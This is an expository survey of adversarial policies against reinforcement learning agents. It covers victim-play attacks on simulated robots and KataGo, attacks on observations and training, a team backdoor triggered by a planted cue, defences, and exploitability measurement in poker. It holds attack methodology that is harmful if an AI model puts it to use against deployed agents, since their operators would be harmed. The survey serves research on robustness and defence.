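# Adversarial policies and other attacks on reinforcement learning agents and superhuman game AIs

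## Agents, games and the ways an attacker can reach them

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. This method has produced programs that play chess and Go better than any human, and researchers also use it to control robots and vehicles. An agent that scores well on average can still be vulnerable to someone who wants it to fail. Attackers can alter what the agent observes or tamper with its training. They can also play against it with an adversarial policy, an opponent that beats one particular trained agent by exploiting its mistakes, without being strong in general. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known example, an adversary that defeats the Go program KataGo but loses to human amateurs.

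### States, rewards and policies

The usual mathematical model of the learning problem is the Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in some state $s$ and the agent takes an action $a$. The environment then moves to a new state $s'$ and gives the agent a number, the reward. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, writes the process as a tuple $(S, A, P, R, \gamma)$: the states, the actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, the rewards, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count against immediate ones. The return is the discounted sum of rewards from a whole run,

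$$G = \sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t .$$

A policy $\pi$ is the rule the agent uses to choose actions, and $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that it takes action $a$ in state $s$. The value $V^\pi(s)$ is the agent's expected return if it starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$. Training searches for a policy with a high expected return.

Board games fit this model well. The position is the state, a move is an action, and the reward is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, with no reward before the end and no discounting. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Go fits this slightly less well because, as Plaat points out, its rule against repeating positions requires a memory of the game so far. Robots and cars also depart from the model, because their sensors deliver only part of the state. In *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of attacks and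 defences, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore prefer a version in which the agent receives an observation $o$ that depends probabilistically on the true state $s$. An attacker who can tamper with $o$ can mislead the agent without changing anything in the world.

With two players the model becomes a Markov game. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, write it as

$$M = (S, (A_\alpha, A_\nu), T, (R_\alpha, R_\nu)),$$

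where $\alpha$ stands for the adversary, $\nu$ for the victim (the trained agent under attack), and the transition function $T$ takes both players' actions. The game is zero-sum if whatever one player gains the other loses, $R_\alpha = -R_\nu$.

Most attacks hold the victim's policy $\pi_\nu$ fixed. From the adversary's side the victim is then just another part of the environment:

$$T_\alpha(s, a_\alpha) = T(s, a_\alpha, a_\nu), \qquad a_\nu \sim \pi_\nu(\cdot \mid s).$$

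With the victim's policy fixed, the attacker faces a one-player problem that any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can work on. Its exact solution is the best response to the victim. Gleave and colleagues justify treating the victim as fixed by arguing that developers of safety-critical systems commonly validate a model and then freeze it, so that retraining cannot introduce new faults. Freezing also prevents the model from learning to counter an attack.

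### How an AlphaZero-style program chooses a move

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced DeepMind's AlphaZero, whose design most strong Go programs have since copied. The design centres on a neural network that takes a position and produces two outputs. The policy head gives a probability for each possible move, and the value head gives a single number that estimates the final result. A program can play from the policy head alone, without looking ahead, and Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo playing this way is roughly as strong as a top-100 European player.

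Monte Carlo tree search adds the look-ahead. The program grows a tree of possible continuations, one position at a time. Each pass down the tree, or playout, starts from the current position and at every step goes to the child $c$ with the highest score. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, the paper that introduced KataGo, uses a score that amounts to

$$\bar{v}_c + k\, p_c\, \frac{\sqrt{n}}{1 + n_c} .$$

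Here $\bar{v}_c$ is the average value estimate over all positions examined so far below $c$, and $p_c$ is the policy head's probability for the move. Of the $n$ playouts that have already left the parent position, $n_c$ went to $c$, and the constant $k$ sets the weight of the second term. The first term favours moves that have turned out well, and the second favours moves that the policy head rates highly but the search has tried relatively little. When a playout reaches a position outside the tree, the program adds that position, runs the network on it and updates the averages above it. At the opponent's turns, the search uses the same network to pick the moves that are worst for the program. After the last playout, the program generally plays the move that received the most playouts. Search effort is usually measured in visits, the number of positions the program examines per move. Ten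 million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

Suppose 84 playouts have left a position, 80 of them through move A (average value 0.55, policy probability 0.6) and 4 through move B (0.50 and 0.1). With Wu's constant of 1.1, the formula gives A a score of about 0.62 and B about 0.70, so the next playout goes to B. A third move, C, is untried and has a policy probability of 0.001. KataGo starts an untried move somewhat below the value of its parent position, which gives C a score of about 0.39. If the average values don't change, the search needs more than 20,000 playouts before it first tries C. Search can therefore correct a bad evaluation, but it is slow to reach moves that the policy head rates near zero.

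The network learns from self-play, that is, from games in which the program plays both sides. It starts with random weights $\theta$. Each finished game yields a result $z$ and, for each position, the distribution $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ of playouts over the possible moves. Training then lowers the loss

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^\top \log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2 .$$

The first part pulls the value estimate $v$ towards the actual result, the second pulls the policy head's probabilities $\mathbf{p}$ towards the moves the search favoured, and the third keeps the weights small. A better network improves the search, which then gives the network better targets. KataGo mixes random noise into the policy probabilities at the root of the tree, with a weight of one quarter, so that the search still considers unusual moves. Wu's main run took 19 days on at most 28 graphics processors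 and produced 4.2 million games, none of them against an outside opponent.

### Enough Go to follow the exploits

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing one stone on an empty point of a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Stones never move once placed. Stones of the same colour that are adjacent along the lines, not diagonally, form a chain. Players loosely use "group" for one chain or for several that depend on each other. The empty points next to a chain are its liberties. A lone stone has four liberties in the middle of the board and two in a corner. When the opponent fills a chain's last liberty, the whole chain is captured and comes off the board, however large it is.

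A group is alive if it has two separate eyes, which are empty spaces it encloses. The opponent can capture a group with only one eye by filling every liberty outside and then playing inside the eye. With two eyes, the opponent would have to fill both at the same time, because a stone in either one alone would have no liberties and capture nothing. A group that cannot get two eyes, and has no other way to avoid capture, is dead even while its stones are still on the board. Good players work out whether a group is alive or dead many moves ahead, since misjudging one big group usually loses the game. A chain can also close into a ring, with some of its liberties inside and some outside. In the cyclic attack, KataGo fails to detect that its own ring is about to be captured.

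A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Most programs use area scoring, which counts the points a player's stones occupy plus the empty points "that reach only her color", in the words of a University of Alberta teaching note. White also gets a few extra points, called komi, for moving second.

Human players normally stop early, agree on which stones are dead and remove them before counting. The Tromp-Taylor rules, a compact rule set popular in computer Go, have no such step. A hopeless but uncaptured stone still counts for its owner, and it prevents the other side from scoring the empty area around it. KataGo trained on variants of these rules with one change, which removes enemy stones from "pass-alive" areas, those that are safe even if their owner always passes. According to KataGo's rules page, a self-play game also ends as soon as pass-alive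 groups and their territory cover the whole board. Dead stones outside pass-alive areas still count, so a player who passes too soon can lose a game that any human referee would say they had won.

In a situation called ko, two Go players could capture and recapture a single stone indefinitely. The superko rule prevents this by forbidding any play that recreates an earlier position of the whole board. A player who wants to retake the stone must therefore play elsewhere first, ideally with a threat that the opponent has to answer.

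### Five channels of attack

Researchers classify attacks by the part of the decision process that the attacker targets, though their categories differ. *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) distinguishes attacks on observations, actions and environment dynamics. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) has only two classes, altered observations and altered dynamics. *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) adds poisoned training environments and hostile agents. In cooperative teams, an attack can also come from a member that works against the rest.

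| Channel | What the attacker controls | When | Typical access to the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| An opponent's behaviour | The legal actions of another agent in the same environment | After training, against a fixed victim | Black-box or gray-box |
| Observations | The input on its way to the victim, usually within a limit on the size of the change | Mostly after training | White-box to calculate the change directly; black-box with a trained attacker or a substitute model |
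| Actions and dynamics | The action that is carried out, or physical conditions such as friction and mass | Mostly after training | Often white-box for altered actions; none to the network for altered surroundings |
| Training signals | Rewards, state transitions or example behaviour | During training | Access to the training environment or data, sometimes to the learner as well |
| A teammate | One member of a cooperative team, or that member's training | During or after training | From control of a single agent up to access to the team's training |

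A white-box attacker can read the network's architecture and weights, and so can calculate which small change to an input would shift the output most. A gray-box attacker can run the victim on any input but cannot read the weights. A black-box attacker can only observe the victim's behaviour. Papers use these labels inconsistently. Gleave and colleagues call their attacker black-box, although it can sample the victim's actions without limit. Wang and colleagues call their access gray-box because their adversary runs KataGo's network on hypothetical future positions during its search. The attacker in Jiang and colleagues' paper knows nothing about the victim's internals but receives everything the victim observes, which is more than most outsiders could get.

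The channels also differ in how much of the system an attacker must first break into. Altering an action might require malware in the actuator that executes it, an example from *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, whereas a changed road surface can make a driving policy fail without any intrusion. Bad weather could do the same, so work on disturbed dynamics overlaps with ordinary reliability engineering. Poisoning requires access during training, but the damage stays in the policy after the attacker has gone. Wu and colleagues describe a team attack in which the agents cooperate normally until a planted trigger appears in their surroundings.

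Jiang and colleagues argue that poisoning, altered observations and injected actions require access that outsiders rarely have, for instance to a commercial game server. An attacker who plays as an opponent needs only to be allowed to play. This is the main reason to take adversarial policies seriously as a practical threat, but the approach also has a drawback for the attacker, as a comparison with adversarial images shows.

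An adversarial image is one whose pixels an attacker has changed, typically by amounts too small for a person to notice, so that a classifier gives the wrong answer. The same attack works on agents that act on camera images, provided the attacker can edit the image before the agent receives it. Gleave and colleagues object that people can seldom do this. A pedestrian can step into the road, but cannot add noise to chosen pixels or make a building disappear. An adversarial policy must work within this limit. The victim's observations are all accurate, and the attacker influences them only through actions that the environment permits, which in Go means placing a stone or passing. The changes need not be small, however, and the adversary has the whole game to produce them. Wang and colleagues apply the same standard to a rival attack on Go programs, which adds two chosen moves to the position.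 They argue that anyone able to dictate an opponent's moves could simply make it resign.

### Average case and worst case

Two hypothetical Go programs, X and Y, play the same hundred opponents. X always beats ninety-nine of them and always loses to the last. Y beats each of them in nine games out of ten. Against an opponent drawn at random, X wins 99% of its games and Y wins 90%, so X looks better on any ordinary ranking. But if an attacker can choose the opponent, X loses every game, while Y still wins 90%.

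Ordinary training aims at the average. Robust training aims at the worst case, which Wu and colleagues write as

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\delta \in \Delta} J(\pi, \delta),$$

where $J$ is the expected return and $\Delta$ is the set of disturbances the attacker may choose from. A great deal depends on $\Delta$. For altered observations it may be a narrow band around the true input. For an opponent in Go it contains every policy that plays legally, far too many to check, so researchers search for a damaging one, and whatever they find shows only that the worst case is at least that bad. (Exploitability measures the same weakness against a true best response.) There was some reason to expect Go programs to do well by this standard, since their training already consists of games against an opponent that is trying to win. Wang and colleagues chose KataGo partly because they thought it would be unusually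 hard to exploit.

Now suppose that the developers of X train it against the hundredth opponent until it wins. X will then withstand a fixed attack, which replays that opponent. In an adaptive attack, the attacker searches for a new way to beat the retrained X. Gleave and colleagues tried both kinds of attack on simulated robots. Further training protected a victim from the adversary it had trained against, but running the same attack method again produced a new adversary that beat it.

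A failed adaptive attack is evidence of robustness only against attacks that use no more effort, so Wang and colleagues report the compute used along with win rates. Counting compute also rules out the trivial success of training an adversary for longer until it is simply a stronger Go player. They look for an adversary that beats the victim but loses to an ordinary player the victim can beat, a non-transitive pattern like rock-paper-scissors.

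## Opponents trained to make simulated robots fail

Gleave and colleagues tested their attack on simulated robots that compete one against one in four games. Trapit Bansal and colleagues had trained these robots through self-play, against randomly chosen older versions of their opponents, and had published the trained networks. In You Shall Not Pass, two humanoids start face to face. The runner wins if it reaches a finish line behind the blocker, and otherwise the blocker wins. Kick and Defend is a penalty shootout between a kicker and a goalkeeper. In Sumo Humans, two humanoids share a round arena, and a robot wins by staying on its feet after the other has fallen. Sumo Ants is the same game with four-legged robots. Each robot observes the position, velocity and contact forces of its own joints, and the positions of its opponent's joints.

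### Training against a frozen victim

The attackers freeze the victim's network, treat it as part of the environment, and train a second network from random weights to beat it. This adversary receives a positive reward for a win, a negative reward for a loss or draw, and no reward before the game ends. Later papers call this procedure victim-play, and the attack on KataGo adds tree search to it.

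The learning algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method that improves a policy in small steps. The adversary plays a batch of games, and PPO then adjusts its network to increase

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min\bigl(\rho_t A_t,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A_t\bigr)\right].$$

The advantage $A_t$ measures how much better an action turned out than the adversary's average in that situation. The ratio $\rho_t$ is the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. Increasing the expression makes good actions more likely and bad ones less likely. The clip removes any further benefit once the ratio has moved by more than $\epsilon$ (20% here), which keeps each update small. The formula doesn't include the victim's weaknesses, so the adversary discovers any weakness only because exploiting it wins games.

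Each adversary trained for 20 million timesteps, which took about eight hours on four processor cores. The victims had trained for between 680 million and 1.36 billion timesteps, so each adversary used less than 3% as many timesteps as its victim. A full attack took somewhat more computation, because Gleave and colleagues first searched for good training settings, then trained five adversaries against each victim and kept the best.

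In You Shall Not Pass, a normal blocker trained through self-play stopped the runner in 47% of games, while the adversary stopped it in 86%. The adversary never stands up. It drops to the floor and lies in a contorted position, and the runner falls over without being touched. In Kick and Defend, the adversary also stays on the ground, and it wins more often than normal opponents against most victims.

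The adversary can't win by collapsing in Sumo Humans, where a robot that falls loses at once, so it learned to kneel in the middle of the arena. One of the three victims fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against the other two, the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games, less than normal opponents did. The attack did badly in Sumo Ants.

### Why the runner falls over

Gleave and colleagues tested whether the adversary won by playing better or by affecting what the victim observed. They blinded the victim by replacing its readings of the opponent's position with a constant, typical starting position, and changed nothing else. The blinded runner did worse against the normal blocker, whose win rate rose from 47% to 78%, but it won 99% of games against the adversary. Since a robot lying on the floor offers little physical resistance, the adversary's pose must have been harming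 the runner through the runner's own observations. An ideal reasoner could never do worse by receiving more information, because it could always ignore it, but the runner had not learned to ignore the adversary's pose.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021) repeated this test in *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games*, with adversaries they had trained by the same method. Blinding the victim raised the share of games it won or drew from 48% to 97% in You Shall Not Pass and from 45% to 97% in Kick and Defend, but only from 65% to 68% in Sumo Humans. So the evidence for confusion is very strong in the two contests where the adversary lies down, but weak in sumo.

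Gleave and colleagues tested whether any strange opponent would have the same effect by running the victims against one opponent that moved at random and another that exerted no force. Both won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and the sumo contests, so strangeness alone was not enough to make the victims fail in those games. In Kick and Defend, they won as many as 30% to 50%.

The researchers also recorded the victim's activations, the internal values its network computes at each timestep, during games against a normal opponent, and fitted a statistical model to them. They used the model to score how likely the victim's activations were in games against other opponents. The adversary produced the least likely activations, but those from the random opponent were only slightly more likely. The random opponent almost never won outside Kick and Defend, so unusual activations can't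 by themselves explain the defeats. The adversary must be driving the network into particular unusual states that lead to bad actions.

Another hypothesis was that victims are easier to attack when the adversary controls more of what they observe. The opponent's joint positions make up 24 of the victim's input values in Sumo Humans, compared with 15 in Sumo Ants, and the adversary won far more often in Sumo Humans. This fits the hypothesis, but the four-legged ants are also harder to topple than the two-legged humanoids, so either difference could explain the result.

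### Retraining the victim

When Gleave and colleagues retrained the runner in You Shall Not Pass, the original adversary's win rate fell from 87% to around 10%. A runner retrained only against the adversary lost its skill against the normal blocker. One retrained against both, chosen at random, kept most of that skill, although the normal blocker's win rate rose from 48% to 57%.

Gleave and colleagues then trained new adversaries against these runners. The new adversaries won at least as often as the first one had, and they beat the original runner too. They won by lying flat on the floor and tripping the runner, whereas the first adversary had won without touching it. Gleave and colleagues took this as a hopeful sign that retraining had stopped the runner from being confused and left the attacker with cruder methods. They did only one round of retraining, so this is a guess about where further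 rounds would lead. They suggested training against a growing population of opponents, which other researchers later tried on the same contests.

### Attacks with a better-chosen objective

PPO rewards the adversary for winning by any means, including ordinary good play. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Policy Training against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, added a term that rewards it for disturbing the victim:

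$$\lVert \hat a_\nu - a_\nu \rVert_1 - \lVert \hat o_\nu - o_\nu \rVert_1 .$$

Here $a_\nu$ and $o_\nu$ are the victim's next action and observation in a recorded game, and the hats mark what they would have been if the adversary had acted differently. The term is large when a small change in what the victim observes causes a large change in what it does. The attacker has no access to the victim's network, so it trains one substitute network to predict the victim's next observation and another to imitate its actions. It then uses the imitation to estimate how strongly the victim is reacting to the adversary at each moment, and gives the term more weight when the reaction is strong. This raised the average win rate from 50% to 60% in You Shall Not Pass and from 90% to 100% in a simulated game of Pong, but the attacker has to know what the victim observes. In *Imitating Opponent to Win*, Bui,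 Mai and Nguyen (2022) also train an imitation of the victim, to help the adversary predict the victim's behavior.

Guo and colleagues changed the objective for a different reason. In a zero-sum game, an adversary that maximises its own reward automatically minimises the victim's. But many games also hand out rewards along the way. In the strategy game StarCraft II, an agent may earn reward for gathering resources, which does nothing to its opponent. Guo and colleagues therefore maximise the difference

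$$V^\alpha(s) - V^\nu(s)$$

between the adversary's value and the victim's, and derive a version of the PPO update for which, in theory, this difference never shrinks from one step to the next. Their attacker has to know the victim's rewards. In StarCraft II, the adversary won 98% of games, against 31% for the original method. In a strictly zero-sum game, the two methods are equivalent.

In Sumo Ants, the new objective instead led the adversary to jump out of the arena, which the rules count as a draw if the robot has not touched its opponent. The adversary rarely won, but it avoided defeat in about 88% of games. This strategy exploits a flaw in the game's rules, and blinding the victim made no difference to it.

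The StarCraft II results also show that a weak test can make a defence look better than it is. Guo and colleagues retrained a victim against the original type of adversary. It won or drew 87% of its games against that adversary, but only 4% against their own stronger one. A victim retrained against the stronger adversary withstood both.

In 2025, Jiang and colleagues handed the design of the objective to a language model. GPT-4o receives a description of the contest and writes four candidate reward functions. The attacker trains briefly on each one, and a second GPT-4o prompt picks the best from the training records and passes it back for the next round. Four rounds and 32 calls to the model were enough. A further stage looks for critical states, the moments at which replacing the victim's action with a random one would do it the most harm, and gives the attacker extra reward for disturbing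 the victim there. Jiang and colleagues compared the methods on the humanoid contests:

| Contest | Method of Gleave and colleagues | Method of Guo and colleagues | Rewards written by GPT-4o | GPT-4o rewards and critical states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sumo Humans | 37% | 51% | 60% | 65% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 51% | 74% | 80% | 85% |
| Kick and Defend | 68% | 80% | 87% | 91% |

The steady rise from left to right calls for some caution. The 51% for the original method in You Shall Not Pass is far below the 86% that Gleave and colleagues reported for the best of their five runs, so the gains may come partly from attacks succeeding more reliably, and less from a higher best result. The reward that GPT-4o wrote for sumo encourages standing upright, controlling the ring and unbalancing the opponent, all of which a normal wrestler should do, so some of the improvement in sumo could be better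 wrestling.

### Attackers with less control or a poorer view

All of these attackers fully control the opponent. Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Adversarial Policies*, consider an attacker who has only partly hijacked it. At each step the opponent follows the attacker's policy $\tilde\pi_\alpha$ with probability $\epsilon$, and otherwise its normal policy $\hat\pi_\alpha$:

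$$\pi_\alpha = (1-\epsilon)\,\hat\pi_\alpha + \epsilon\,\tilde\pi_\alpha .$$

They prove that such an attack can change the victim's expected return by at most $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$ when rewards lie between 0 and 1. The bound is loose. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, no policy can earn a return above 100, while the bound is 20,000$\epsilon$, so it is informative only if the attacker is in control for less than one step in 200.

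Partial control also makes an attack harder to notice. A robot writhing on the floor is easy to spot, even in a single still image. In a simulated sumo contest, Liu and colleagues found that an adversary in control of the opponent 20% of the time shifted the victim's observations away from what it usually sees much less than a fully controlling adversary with the same win rate.

An attacker may also see only part of the game. *SUB-PLAY* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2024) attacks a team of slow predators by training the faster prey they chase, which can't always see them. The prey learns a separate policy for each possible number of visible predators and switches between policies during the game. Against three predators, it learns four policies, for zero to three visible predators. Some of these situations are rare, so the method copies experience between neighbouring cases to give each policy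 enough to learn from. Across three kinds of restricted view, the attack cut the predators' performance to between 52% and 59% of its normal level. It improved on plain victim-play by 27% to 50%.

It is less clear that these prey exploit mistakes. The normal level is easy to beat because it comes from games against prey that move in a fixed direction until they bump into something. The attack worked even when the prey received no information about the predators, and recordings show the trained prey racing to the edge of the map at full speed, which may just be a good way to flee. But the attack also did better than prey trained by self-play, so competent fleeing may not be the whole explanation.

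The attacker does not have to be an opponent. Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, train bystanders, such as a neutral unit in StarCraft II or another car on a simulated road. The bystander has no part in the victim's task and doesn't know the victim's rewards. It earns a reward when the victim takes damage or is delayed in its task. Because the bystander observes only part of the scene, a separate network learns from each game's final outcome to estimate these rewards at each step. In four StarCraft II scenarios, the victims' win rates fell from at least 95% to at most 10%. In a highway scenario, they fell from 100% to 12%, and at an intersection from 72% to 28%. Since delay counts as success, a car could do well by getting in the way, without causing the victim to make any error.

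### Defences with a proof

Retraining against one adversary at a time can cycle, as each side adapts to the other's latest policy. Liu and colleagues try to prevent this by making the two sides learn at different speeds. They look for the victim policy that performs best in the worst case against an opponent that the attacker partly or fully controls.

In the exact version of the algorithm, the adversary trains until it finds a best response to the victim, the victim takes one small step to improve against it, and the adversary starts again. Finding a best response every time takes a lot of computation, so an approximate version trains both sides at once and gives the adversary a much higher learning rate. The victim then always faces an opponent that has nearly finished adapting to it.

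Liu and colleagues prove that the victim's exploitability, averaged over training, comes within any chosen margin $\delta$ of the lowest possible. The number of steps required grows only polynomially with $1/\delta$ and with the numbers of states and actions. The proof assumes that the policy is a table with a separate entry for every action in every state, but a humanoid robot has a continuous range of states. The version that takes less compute also trains very slowly, because the victim's learning rate must scale with $\delta^8$. Halving the margin makes that rate 256 times smaller.

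The guarantee does not hold for the ordinary neural networks and learning rates that the authors use in practice. The exact algorithm gave the least exploitable policies in Kuhn poker, a toy game with three cards. In simulated sumo, the two-speed version resisted new attacks better than self-play or training with equal learning rates.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2023) propose another defence with a proof, *PATROL*, and report that it improves both robustness and ordinary performance over existing training methods. According to Peng and colleagues, PATROL treats the contest as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a policy and the other responds, and its theory covers two-player zero-sum games. They tested it against their neutral attackers in the simplest StarCraft II scenario. Under attack, an undefended victim won 4% of games and one trained with PATROL won 82%. When Peng and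 colleagues retrained the attackers and changed how many there were, the defended victim's win rate fell to 38%. This doesn't contradict the proof, because changing the number of neutral attackers falls outside the two-player setting, but it shows that a guarantee may offer little protection against attacks that break its assumptions.

### Were the victims simply weak?

There is considerable evidence that these robots were never very good. Their networks are small, with two layers of 64 units in the part that Gleave and colleagues analysed, and controlling a humanoid body is hard. A limp or randomly moving opponent could win up to half its games in Kick and Defend. Guo and colleagues found that the victim in that contest won 12% of games against regular opponents before anyone attacked it, so a high win rate for an adversary is unremarkable. Their StarCraft II victim won 46% against regular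 opponents, and retraining against the adversary raised this to 83%, so it could not have been close to the best possible play beforehand.

The results from You Shall Not Pass are the strongest evidence against the objection that the victims were generally weak. The runner beat the normal blocker in about half its games and almost never lost to limp or random opponents. When it could not observe the adversary, it won 99% of the time. It had the physical skill to run past a robot lying on the floor, and failed to do so only when it received accurate information about the robot's position.

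Even so, the result shows only that a moderately skilled agent can have a specific and severe flaw. Further training might have removed the flaw, and experiments with simulated robots can't settle this because nobody knows how well such a contest can be played. Go programs are a better test because their victories over the best human players give an independent measure of their skill.

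## Measuring how exploitable an agent is

Matches against professionals show how strong a Go program usually is, but not how badly it can lose. Game theory has a measure for this, called exploitability, that doesn't require human opponents. It is the difference between a policy's result against the opponent that does best against it and the result that perfect play would guarantee.

### Best responses and the value of a game

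Let $u_\nu(\pi_\nu, \pi_\alpha)$ be the victim's expected payoff when it plays against an adversary with policy $\pi_\alpha$. In a zero-sum game, a best response to the victim is any policy that makes this payoff as low as possible:

$$b(\pi_\nu) \in \arg\min_{\pi_\alpha} u_\nu(\pi_\nu, \pi_\alpha).$$

The value of the game is the highest payoff that the victim's side could guarantee if it played perfectly:

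$$v_\nu = \max_{\pi_\nu} \min_{\pi_\alpha} u_\nu(\pi_\nu, \pi_\alpha).$$

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by switching alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy earns at least the value of the game against every opponent. Exploitability is the amount by which a policy falls short of that guarantee. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, define it as

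$$\varepsilon(\pi_\nu) = v_\nu - u_\nu(\pi_\nu, b(\pi_\nu)).$$

A program usually has to play both sides of a game, such as Black and White in Go, so researchers average its exploitability over the two. Averaging also removes the need to know the value of the game for each colour, which nobody knows for Go, because the value of a pair of games with the colours swapped is zero.

Many papers instead report NashConv, which adds up what each player in a pair could gain by switching to a best response:

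$$\text{NashConv}(\pi) = \sum_i \bigl[u_i(b(\pi_{-i}), \pi_{-i}) - u_i(\pi)\bigr],$$

where $\pi_{-i}$ is the policy of player $i$'s opponent. With two players, NashConv is twice the average exploitability.

In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the value of the game is 0 and the equilibrium is to play each move a third of the time. Suppose a player chooses rock 40% of the time and the other two moves 30% each. An opponent who always plays paper wins 40% of the games and loses 30%, for an average gain of 0.1 per game. Always playing rock gains nothing, and always playing scissors loses 0.1. No mixture of the three moves can do better than the best of them, so paper is the best response and the player's exploitability is 0.1. An opponent who always plays paper is far more exploitable than the player, because constant scissors would beat it every time.

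### Why a high rating gives no protection

Competitions often rank players by Elo rating, a number calculated from results against the other players in a pool. A player rated $R_A$ should score an average of

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

against a player rated $R_B$, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half. The rating depends on who is in the pool. In a rock-paper-scissors club where everyone else always plays scissors, a member who always plays rock wins every game and tops the ratings, with an exploitability of 1, the highest possible. A member who picks moves at random has an exploitability of 0 and scores 50% against everybody.

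The same gap exists in real programs. Johanson and colleagues calculated the exact exploitability of seven entries in the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition that played two-player limit Texas hold'em, in which the rules fix the size of every bet. Rockhopper was the top-ranked program. The figures are in thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced opening bets) per game.

| Program | Average result against Rockhopper | Exploitability |
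|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean.IRO | −3 | 135 |
| Hyperborean.TBR | −1 | 141 |
| GGValuta | −7 | 237 |
| Rockhopper | n/a | 300 |
| GS6.IRO | −37 | 318 |
| PULPO | −9 | 399 |
| Littlerock | −77 | 422 |

Rockhopper narrowly beat both versions of Hyperborean but was more than twice as exploitable. PULPO was even more exploitable, yet it won the event that ranked programs by total winnings. For comparison, a program that folds every hand has an exploitability of 750. Littlerock did worst on both measures, so the two seem somewhat related in practice. A heavy defeat proves that a program is exploitable by at least the amount it lost, but victories don't limit how much another opponent could win from it.

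### Exact calculation in small games

If the victim's full policy is available, an algorithm can find a best response by working backwards from the end of the game. At the victim's turns, it averages over the actions the victim might take, and at the adversary's turns, it picks the action with the highest value. Poker complicates this because the adversary can't see the victim's cards. The adversary must choose one action for all the deals that look the same to it, so the algorithm weights each deal by the probability that the victim would have reached this point with those cards.

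Limit hold'em has about $9 \times 10^{17}$ game states, and visiting each one would take ten years at three billion states per second. Johanson and colleagues instead went through the much smaller tree of public events (bets and shared cards) and evaluated all of a player's possible hands together at each point. They also merged situations that differ only in interchangeable suits, and split the work into 24,570 independent parts. The calculation then took 76 days of processor time, or just over a day on 72 processors.

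Poker programmers usually solved a simplified game and used the solution in the real one. Exact measurement also revealed a problem with this method that had not shown up in tournaments. As the solving algorithm ran, the solution's exploitability kept falling in the simplified game, but in real poker it fell quickly at first and then slowly rose.

Exact methods have since been extended to larger games. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) released exact calculations for five large games and used them to compare learning algorithms over 7,000 training runs. But *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still relies on head-to-head matches for games too large to traverse in full. Go has about $10^{170}$ positions, far too many for an exact calculation.

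### Lower bounds from imperfect attackers

In larger games, researchers build the best attacker they can and measure how much it wins. Any attacker is just one of the policies that a best response has to match or beat, so

$$\varepsilon(\pi_\nu) \ge v_\nu - u_\nu(\pi_\nu, \pi_\alpha) \quad \text{for every } \pi_\alpha .$$

In Go, with payoffs of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss and both sides taking each colour equally often, if an attacker wins a share $w$ of its games against an agent, the agent's exploitability is at least $2w - 1$. A 90% win rate therefore implies an exploitability of at least 0.8 out of a possible 1. At win rates of 50% or less, the bound adds no information because exploitability can't be negative.

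Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, built a cheap attacker of this kind for no-limit hold'em, where players may bet any amount they have. Their method, local best response, keeps a probability $q(h)$ for each of the 1,326 two-card hands $h$ that the victim might hold. After every action $a$ by the victim, the attacker looks up how likely that action was with each hand and updates by Bayes' rule:

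$$q(h) \leftarrow \frac{q(h)\,\pi_\nu(a \mid s, h)}{\sum_{h'} q(h')\,\pi_\nu(a \mid s, h')} .$$

It then looks one action ahead and assumes that neither player will bet again afterwards. If the pot holds $P$, calling costs $c$ and the attacker's chance of winning is $w$, a call is worth $wP - (1-w)c$. If it raises by $x$, the victim folds with probability $f$, and against the hands that stay in, the attacker's chance of winning changes to $w'$. The raise is worth

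$$fP + (1-f)\bigl[w'(P + x) - (1-w')(c + x)\bigr].$$

Suppose the pot is 10, calling costs 4 and the attacker wins 40% of the time. Calling is then worth 1.6. If the attacker raises by 10 instead, the victim folds half the time, and the attacker wins 25% of the hands where the victim calls. Raising is therefore worth 2.25, so the attacker raises.

The top three programs in the 2016 poker competition finished within 24 thousandths of a big blind per hand of one another. Lisý and Bowling tested two of them, along with two older programs from the University of Alberta, and found that each could lose more than 3,180 thousandths of a big blind per hand to its worst opponent. Folding every hand would have lost less than a quarter as much.

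Local best response can also miss most of an agent's exploitability. A player who always calls is exploitable for about 50 big blinds per hand, but the method won only 34 when it could bet in every round, because it went all in as soon as it was the favourite. When it had to wait until the last two rounds to bet, it won 49. Against one of the Alberta programs, the same restriction raised its winnings from 0.619 to 5.062 big blinds per hand.

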